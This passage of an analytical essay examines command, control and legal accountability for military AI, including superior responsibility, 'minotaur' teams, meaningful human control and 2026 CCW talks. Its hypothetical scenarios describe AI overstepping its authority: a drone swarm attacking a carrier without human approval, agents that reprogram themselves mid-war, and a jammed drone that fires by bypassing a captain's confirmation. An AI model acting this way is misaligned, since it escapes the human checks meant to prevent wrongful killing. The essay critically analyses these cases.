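A test based on practical ability might seem to favor treating software as a commander. Software that assigns forces could take drones away from a crew that was misusing them, or hold back an order to fire instead of passing it on. It could also report a suspected crime to the military police, and the tribunal's judges held in an earlier case that submitting such reports can show the ability to punish.

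But Article 28 applies to persons and depends on what they knew or should have known. A court cannot imprison a program, and the threat of prison would not deter one. The ICTY quoted the postwar Nuremberg tribunal's remark that crimes against international law are "committed by men, not by abstract entities", and that the law can be enforced only by punishing individuals. The Nuremberg judges had states in mind, but their reasoning also applies to computers. Software fails the legal test, however capable it is, because the purpose of criminal law is to punish and deter people.

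The doctrine is also hard to apply when software or a drone does the harm. A superior is liable for a subordinate's crime, and under Article 30 a crime normally requires intent and knowledge. A drone that mistakes a fishing boat for a minelayer has committed no crime, so the port commander cannot be guilty as its superior. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander or someone else was directly guilty, for instance by ordering the attack while knowing what the drone would hit.

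### When the commander's control becomes thin

Suppose jamming cuts off the eastern patrol ship, and the software places it in a cell under another captain. That night the ship's crew shoots survivors from a sunken minelayer. The cell's captain was in radio contact and could have stopped them. The port commander had no contact with the ship, but can investigate and send the crew for trial once contact returns, and might be liable for failing to do so. If the software had instead moved the ship among five captains before dawn, some of them might never have had enough power over the crew to count as its superiors.

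Judges have no fixed list of signs of effective control. According to the IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control*, they must consider anything that might impede a superior's ability to prevent or punish crimes. Jamming would be relevant, as would software that acts faster than a person can follow. If courts applied the same test to drones, it would depend entirely on whether the superior could prevent the crime, because a superior cannot punish a drone.

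A court also could not assume that the commander had control just because no other person did. The IRMCT's *Superior responsibility* excerpts an appeal by the Bosnian general Enver Hadžihasanović, whose corps had fought alongside a detachment of mujahideen. The trial judges had reasoned partly that the detachment answered to nobody else, and that his corps had chosen to use it in combat and had benefited. The appeal judges held that neither point proved effective control, but left open whether using such a force could create another form of responsibility. Similarly, the port commander may use the software and benefit from it without having enough control over the forces it assigns to be liable as their superior.

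The case against commanders therefore weakens as they keep less control, and the software that has taken over cannot be tried. Newton and Kuhlman (2010) argued that the test rests on outdated ideas of hierarchy and increasingly risks letting culpable commanders escape liability. Forces that change commanders whenever a radio link fails would make this problem worse.

The presumption that appointed commanders have effective control would still help prosecutors somewhat, but if a commander disputes it, prosecutors have to prove that control beyond reasonable doubt. The software's log could show that the commander had four seconds to object. A court could also examine the earlier decision to let the software act that fast, especially if the commander knew that nobody could stop it.

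The U.S. Army has a stricter rule, which holds commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do. This responsibility is professional rather than criminal, and an officer can lose a command over a mistake that no criminal court would punish.

### Staffs and software

Defenders of machine control can point out that staffs like Slim's have always drafted plans without commanding, and that software would only do the same.

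The legal test supports this comparison. A chief of staff may have enormous influence over a general without having effective control, and much the same is true of software whose advice the general nearly always takes.

Pigeau and McCann's table gives the opposite result. A staff officer who invents a convoy system creates a new process, and is therefore commanding at that moment. In their theory, staffs have always done some of the commanding, and software that replaces them would take over that work. The claim that staffs draft without commanding is true only if command means authority, so people who disagree about the claim may still agree about everything a staff does.

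Under either definition, staff officers still differ from software in some ways. A commander can ask a staff officer what the staff nearly included in the plan and why they left it out. Staff officers also have duties of their own. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a superior's order excuses a subordinate only if the subordinate had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. A major who helps plan an attack on a hospital can therefore face trial, and so has a personal reason to refuse. If software drafts the plan, one fewer person has that reason. A developer could train the software to refuse such requests, but the commander or a technician might be able to change the software.

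### When advice works like an order

The military analyst Paul Scharre popularized the *centaur*, which has a human head on a horse's body, as an image for teams in which people direct machines. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect that in many teams a machine will direct people instead. They compare these teams to the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body.

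They argue that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Machines can identify and rank targets, but they struggle to cross mud, clear a building or repair an engine. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms already determine where goods go and what workers collect, and workers receive their instructions on handheld devices. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024) describes machines such as crossbows, tanks and airplanes as aids to people in the physical world. In a minotaur team, people instead give physical help to a machine that does much of the thinking.

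A machine could come to command soldiers without any general appointing it. Soldiers may start with an AI assistant in a headset that combines data from many sensors. People tend to trust a system that has usually been right, and the assistant may detect things the wearer cannot see, so ignoring it could endanger the rest of the squad. Eventually, Sparrow and Henschke write, its advice may acquire "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders".

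They think the case for such teams is strong because the teams could reduce deaths from friendly fire, expose soldiers to less risk and win battles. They take seriously the objection that a machine would treat soldiers as mere tools, but reply that human generals also send soldiers to die for purposes the soldiers did not choose. They still feel that something would be wrong with giving a machine the authority to do so. They suspect that the law will eventually assign blame to a person higher in the chain of command. The rulings on effective control suggest that this would require new law, at least where that person could not have intervened.

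Sparrow and Henschke also give the best reply to their own thesis when they concede that whether a team is a minotaur or a centaur depends on where one draws its boundary. A ship's crew that follows its software's directions is a minotaur, but if the team includes the port commander who wrote the software's tasks, it is a centaur. They answer that the smaller boundary still matters because the crew takes directions from a machine. Both descriptions are accurate, so choosing between them does not settle who commands.

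How often people overrule the machine is an empirical question. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the operators of some automated guns already defer to the guns so much that the teams are "minotaurs", in which the machine directs the humans, but they give no figures. Operators in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment treated the software's plans as drafts to improve, so deference depends partly on how the system is designed.

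Whether machine control amounts to command also depends on what happens to people who refuse. Software's advice to a captain becomes an order only if the navy disciplines captains who ignore it. Even then, the authority behind the order belongs to the admiral who made the rule.

### Battles too fast for people

James Johnson, a researcher at the University of Aberdeen, warns that automating the whole cycle of military decisions would make AI a de facto strategic actor, whether or not anybody intended it. He makes this argument in a commentary for the European Leadership Network based on his article *The AI Commander Problem*.

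His invented example is a war over Taiwan in 2027. A swarm of Chinese drones, low on power and out of contact, learns that an American carrier group is approaching and attacks it without human approval. The Pentagon then sends a bomber, supported by drones, to strike a base that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. China attacks American bases in Japan and Guam and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii. Each side intends its moves to be limited but cannot convey this to the other.

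The swarm crosses the line Clark and colleagues draw between command and control, since nobody gave it the task of attacking the carrier and it approved the attack itself. But the term "strategic actor" describes the consequences of the attack. A drifting mine could also sink a carrier and start a wider war, and nobody would call the mine a commander. The swarm differs because it selected the target and decided to attack, which a rule could forbid it to do.

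Johnson recommends such rules. He wants thorough testing, clear protocols, limits on what AI may decide and human approval of critical decisions. Clark and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, so the dispute is narrower than the phrase "AI commander" suggests. Johnson also wrote that machines cannot reliably complement people in command and control. The later Air Force experiments have weakened that claim, at least for short planning tasks.

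*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defense institute in Hawaii, replies that much of the ethical anxiety about military AI is misplaced, because artillery and bombers had already put a growing distance between those who use force and those it harms. This is true of physical distance, but a gunner ten miles away still fires at a target that a person chose, whereas in Johnson's story no person chose the carrier.

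Lacey expects such decisions to become normal. He predicts that AI will run the decisive early engagements of future wars, and that a country that keeps people in even a supervisory role will lose. People must still decide whether to start a war, although defensive systems would respond to an attack without waiting for them.

In Lacey's scenario, command agents at tactical, operational and strategic levels direct thousands of drone swarms, and higher agents can override lower ones. If a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 on the first, a tactical agent can reassign some of the remaining 9,000. If losses in the Taiwan Strait become very heavy, an operational agent can bring in forces from other regions or even abandon operations in the strait. People contribute beforehand by working with AI on a commander's intent, which Lacey calls "humanity's last order" and which may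 run to tens of thousands of pages.

One could defend this as an extreme form of human command, in which every decision follows from what people wrote. If the intent specifies when to give up a target, an agent that gives it up is carrying out an established procedure, which Pigeau and McCann's table classes as control. But Lacey also expects the systems to reprogram themselves during the fighting and try methods that nobody had considered. Judged by function, that is command, and abandoning the strait is a choice of tasks. A court could try only the people who wrote the intent, yet they could not prevent anything after the first seconds.

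There are also more ordinary reasons to doubt Lacey's prediction about speed. He warns that the systems may be brittle in situations outside their training data, which would be a reason to keep people able to intervene. Much of war also moves at the speed of vehicles. A drone flying at 185 kilometers an hour takes about 42 minutes to cross the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest point, a distance of about 130 kilometers. No person could steer thousands of drones around incoming fire, but a commander would have time during the crossing to decide whether to call them back.

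## Two meanings of control: weapons debates and military command

Campaigners and diplomats who debate autonomous weapons want people to keep *meaningful human control*, a standard for how far people must direct and answer for the use of force. A commander who can call back drones in flight still has control of them in this sense. Clark and colleagues want people to hand much control to software, but they use "control" in a different sense, so an armed force could adopt both proposals.

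### Article 36's proposal

*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, is an early statement of the standard. The British government had just promised Parliament that people would always control the operation of weapons. But in 2011 its defense ministry had written that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires on its own. The ministry thought this could be legal if the drone's software properly assessed the rules of war.

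Article 36 replied that the promise meant little without a definition. Even a fully autonomous weapon has somebody who sets some limits on its mission, so "human control" could describe any weapon. For control to be meaningful, the people planning and launching an attack need to know about the target area, why each target was suggested, the mission's aim and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

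The group wanted this control over each individual attack. One attack may include several targets, such as a row of minelayers at a pier. But control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require someone to consider the target and its surroundings at the time. Others soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that the shorter phrase could mean control over attacks, whole weapon systems or their critical functions.

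Some weapons already fire automatically, including guns that defend ships against missiles. Article 36 noted that the usual argument for their legality is that the operator understands what the sensor reacts to and limits where and for how long the weapon is switched on. The port commander could make the same argument for setting the missile battery to automatic in one sector during a raid.

### Tracking and tracing

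Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the phrase more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a philosophical theory of responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. They treated an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act, and drew from the theory two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

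The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The system must also be one that would have responded correctly if the facts had been different. For example, one program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, but it did well only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

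The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

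Neither condition requires anyone to be near the attack in space or time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with critics who say a person must always decide shortly before each attack. They also reject the view that following NATO's existing targeting procedures is enough, because a general can follow a procedure without understanding the weapon. The general would need to know, for example, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the staff could switch it off in time, and whether an enemy could take it over.

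Article 36 would probably object to a drone that picks a boat to attack hours after launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept the drone if it reliably responded to the right reasons and its commander understood it. Meeting their standard does not guarantee that an attack is lawful. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of the weapon, which is partly why the commander is to blame.

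### How this differs from control in C2

The table compares these ideas with control in the ordinary military sense, the coordination and regulation of forces.

| | Control in C2 | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| Object of control | The movements, timing and cooperation of forces | The use of force, and for Article 36 each attack |
| Who exercises it | The commander and staff, or largely software in the mosaic proposal | Only people: those who plan and launch the attack, or for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven anyone from designer to commander |
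| When | Throughout an operation | At each attack, or at any point from design to use |
| Failure | Forces do not carry out what the commander intends | An attack happens that nobody properly understood or can fairly answer for |

Either kind of control can fail without the other failing. If a muddled schedule sends both patrol ships to the same end of the channel, control has failed in the C2 sense, but nobody has lost control over the use of force. People can also lose control over the use of force in a strike that the software coordinates perfectly.

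### One strike in two versions

Suppose the port commander writes a task order to stop minelayers from using the channel at night. The software pairs a drone that watches the channel with a patrol ship that carries missiles, plans the ship's route and keeps friendly vessels out of the line of fire. The commander accepts the plan.

In one version, the drone sends pictures to the ship's captain, who sees a boat lowering mines and fires. The software has done the pairing and scheduling, which is machine control in the C2 sense and resembles work that staffs already do. The strike also meets Article 36's standard, because the captain had the information, chose to fire and will be accountable for it.

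In the other version, everything is the same except that the drone's software itself fires the ship's missile when it identifies a minelayer. It has learned to identify minelayers as boats that repeatedly stop and lower objects over the side. At 2 a.m. it sinks a fishing boat that was setting crab traps.

The coordination worked as planned. The ship and the drone were in the right places, the line of fire was clear, and the missile hit the boat the software had chosen. But the software failed the tracking condition in the same way as the program that mistook snow for wolves. It responded to a pattern of movement that minelayers share with some fishing boats.

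Whether the strike passes the tracing condition depends on what people knew. Suppose tests had shown that the software identifies 95 percent of minelayers and wrongly flags 2 percent of fishing boats. Suppose also that 20 of every 1,000 boats in the channel at night are minelayers and the other 980 are fishing boats. The software would flag 19 minelayers and about 20 fishing boats. It would classify about 98 percent of boats correctly, yet roughly half of the boats it attacked would be fishing boats.

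The port commander expects to answer for the strike but has heard only that the software is "98 percent accurate" and greatly overestimates it. The engineers know its error rates but assume a person will look at each boat before anyone fires, so they do not consider themselves responsible for the strike. So nobody meets both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who have had too little training with it.

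The commander's authority is nevertheless complete. The commander had OPCON of the ship, wrote the task order, released the units and could have rejected the plan. Under the U.S. Army's rule, such a commander is responsible for the result. The rule makes somebody answerable for the fishermen's deaths even if nobody understood what would happen to them. Criminal courts look beyond formal authority and ask whether a superior had effective control over subordinates.

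The wording allows the defense that the commander was "in a position to understand" the software because the error rates were in a manual. But this reading would make the condition very easy to meet, and it fits poorly with the example of the undertrained commander, who presumably had a manual too.

The condition is also weak because one person anywhere in the chain can satisfy it. If the chief engineer had known both the error rates and the local traffic, and had accepted responsibility, the strike would have met the condition even if the commander knew neither. An armed force has good reason to require also that the person who understands the weapon can stop it.

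Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a remedy besides better software, which is to change the surroundings so that a system meets fewer hard cases, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. If closing the channel to fishing at night cut the number of fishing boats from 980 to 50, the software would wrongly flag about one fishing boat for every 19 minelayers it found.

The port could also have the captain confirm each target, but only if the captain has time to examine it. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not have meaningful control. Witnesses at the September 2026 congressional hearing on AI targeting raised a similar concern.

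### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Diplomats have debated the standard under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. Hepworth and colleagues report that by 2025 the treaty's group of government experts had moved away from "meaningful human control" and adopted "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's chair used the new phrase in the title of a 2025 background paper, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

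Under the new phrase, a gun defending a ship in open water may need less supervision than a drone over a town, but the phrase does not specify who decides what the context requires. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that omits the word "control".

The military sense of control has also entered the talks. In March 2026 the experts' draft referred to a "chain of human command and control", according to *Box V* (2026), a statement by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots. The campaign welcomed a paragraph on helping users understand how their systems function. It called such understanding, which is also half of the tracing condition, a key component of meaningful human control.

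On September 4, 2026, the experts adopted a report by consensus. They define a lethal autonomous weapon as any set of weapons and technical parts "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, killing people, without intervention by an operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that this definition could cover a loose network that uses different sensors, computers and weapons in each attack. It might not be possible to say beforehand which combination would count.

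That description fits a mosaic force well, and a legal review of each weapon alone would miss how the units behave together. In the second version of the strike, the commander accepted the plan hours before the missile flew, and diplomats could disagree about whether that counts as human intervention under the definition.

The experts' report was weaker than some earlier drafts. In *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, Yu (2026) relayed a news report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats deleted wording that would have required AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. If the account is right, the deletion matters for tracing, because a commander can hardly understand the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*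 (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva that November but did not agree to start negotiations. A large majority of the parties wanted binding rules, by the campaign's count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots). But the conference works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final hours. On the morning of November 21 the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled legal status and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold is a critic of the outcome, but *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*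 (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that the states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

The older phrase is still used outside the experts' drafts. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

### Meaningful human command

In April 2026, Hepworth and colleagues proposed replacing the phrase with *meaningful human command*, in which a machine acts on its own within the limits of a human commander's intent. Their slogan, "human command, AI-supported control", closely resembles the formula in the mosaic study.

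Proponents of human command with machine control argue that it makes little sense to build a machine that can act alone and then require constant supervision. Supervision needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam or exploit, and waiting for a person gives up much of the machine's speed. They also point out that armed forces assign responsibility through command, so a standard based on control fits badly with military law and institutions. They want a standard that covers all military AI, including supply vehicles and planning software.

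These are good reasons to reject constant supervision, but not every account of meaningful human control requires it. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require neither direct oversight nor the ability to intervene at the time of an attack. A machine that reliably followed its commander's intent, under a commander who understood the machine, might well satisfy both of their conditions. The new proposal conflicts more clearly with Article 36's demand for timely human consideration of each attack.

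Hepworth and colleagues also doubt that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, because their use always results from a chain of human decisions. The strike on the fishing boat followed such a chain, from the engineers' decisions to the commander's, but none of the people involved both understood the software and felt responsible for the attack.

The meaning of "control" shifts in their proposal too. They use the word for carrying out a mission locally, which a machine could do. But the Australian doctrine they quote defines control as a commander's authority over part of the activities of subordinate organizations, much as NATO did in 1988. A machine with control in that sense would have authority over forces, which they do not propose.

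Their main example is the crewless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to surgery. They also used this example to rate machines against the principles of mission command. Enemy missiles have ruled out a helicopter. The commander gives the vehicle its orders aloud, and it offers three routes, estimating the travel time, chance of detection, energy needed and risk of breakdown for each. Before choosing, the commander tests how changes such as a different speed would affect the risks. The vehicle then repeats back the mission and its limits, as a soldier would.

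In the story, the commander must know what the vehicle can and cannot do before giving it a mission. This requires realistic training with the vehicle, which passed tests for this kind of mission months earlier. The commander must also state the purpose, the priorities and the acceptable risk in a form the machine can use, specify which events it must report, and judge from its reply whether it has interpreted the mission correctly. A commander who can do this is likely to meet the tracing condition. The port commander who knew only the 98 percent figure would fail both that condition and Hepworth and colleagues' standard.

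### When contact is lost

Critics could object that the new standard loosens just when a machine is hardest to supervise. In the story, the vehicle loses contact and takes a detour that Hepworth and colleagues treat as beyond its authority. They describe this as a failsafe mode with a higher level of autonomy. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is already partway through the detour.

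This is sensible for an ambulance, since waiting for an answer could kill the soldier, but it would be dangerous for a weapon, because an enemy could loosen its limits by jamming it. Suppose an armed drone at the port may fire only after a captain confirms the target. Jamming cuts it off from the captain, and it sees a boat lowering something into the water. If it reasons that the commander wants the channel open and fires, it bypasses the captain's check when a mistake would be especially serious.

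Hepworth and colleagues would probably reply that a machine that is out of contact must still follow the commander's intent and the legal and ethical limits its designers built in. A human subordinate who loses contact has similar freedom. They could add that their proposal does not require an armed drone to have as much freedom as an ambulance, because the commander can forbid the drone to fire when it is cut off.

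This reply works if the commander decides beforehand which limits may loosen. In the story, the orders do not mention lost contact, so the vehicle's extra freedom comes from its design. The commander would have meaningful command of that decision only if training had covered how the vehicle behaves when it loses contact. Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, dealt with this better in an earlier version of the idea by proposing directives written in advance, like those in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves.

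A directive for the port could let a drone change its search pattern when it loses contact but never fire without a captain's confirmation. The drone might then have to let a real minelayer pass. The commander could instead allow it to fire without confirmation in an area closed to all civilian boats, and would be responsible for that choice.

The comparison with a human subordinate is weaker because the threat of losing a career cannot deter a drone from exceeding its orders. Hepworth and colleagues would also let a machine divide its mission into parts and give them to other machines. A ban on firing would have to reach all of those machines, including any the commander did not know had joined.
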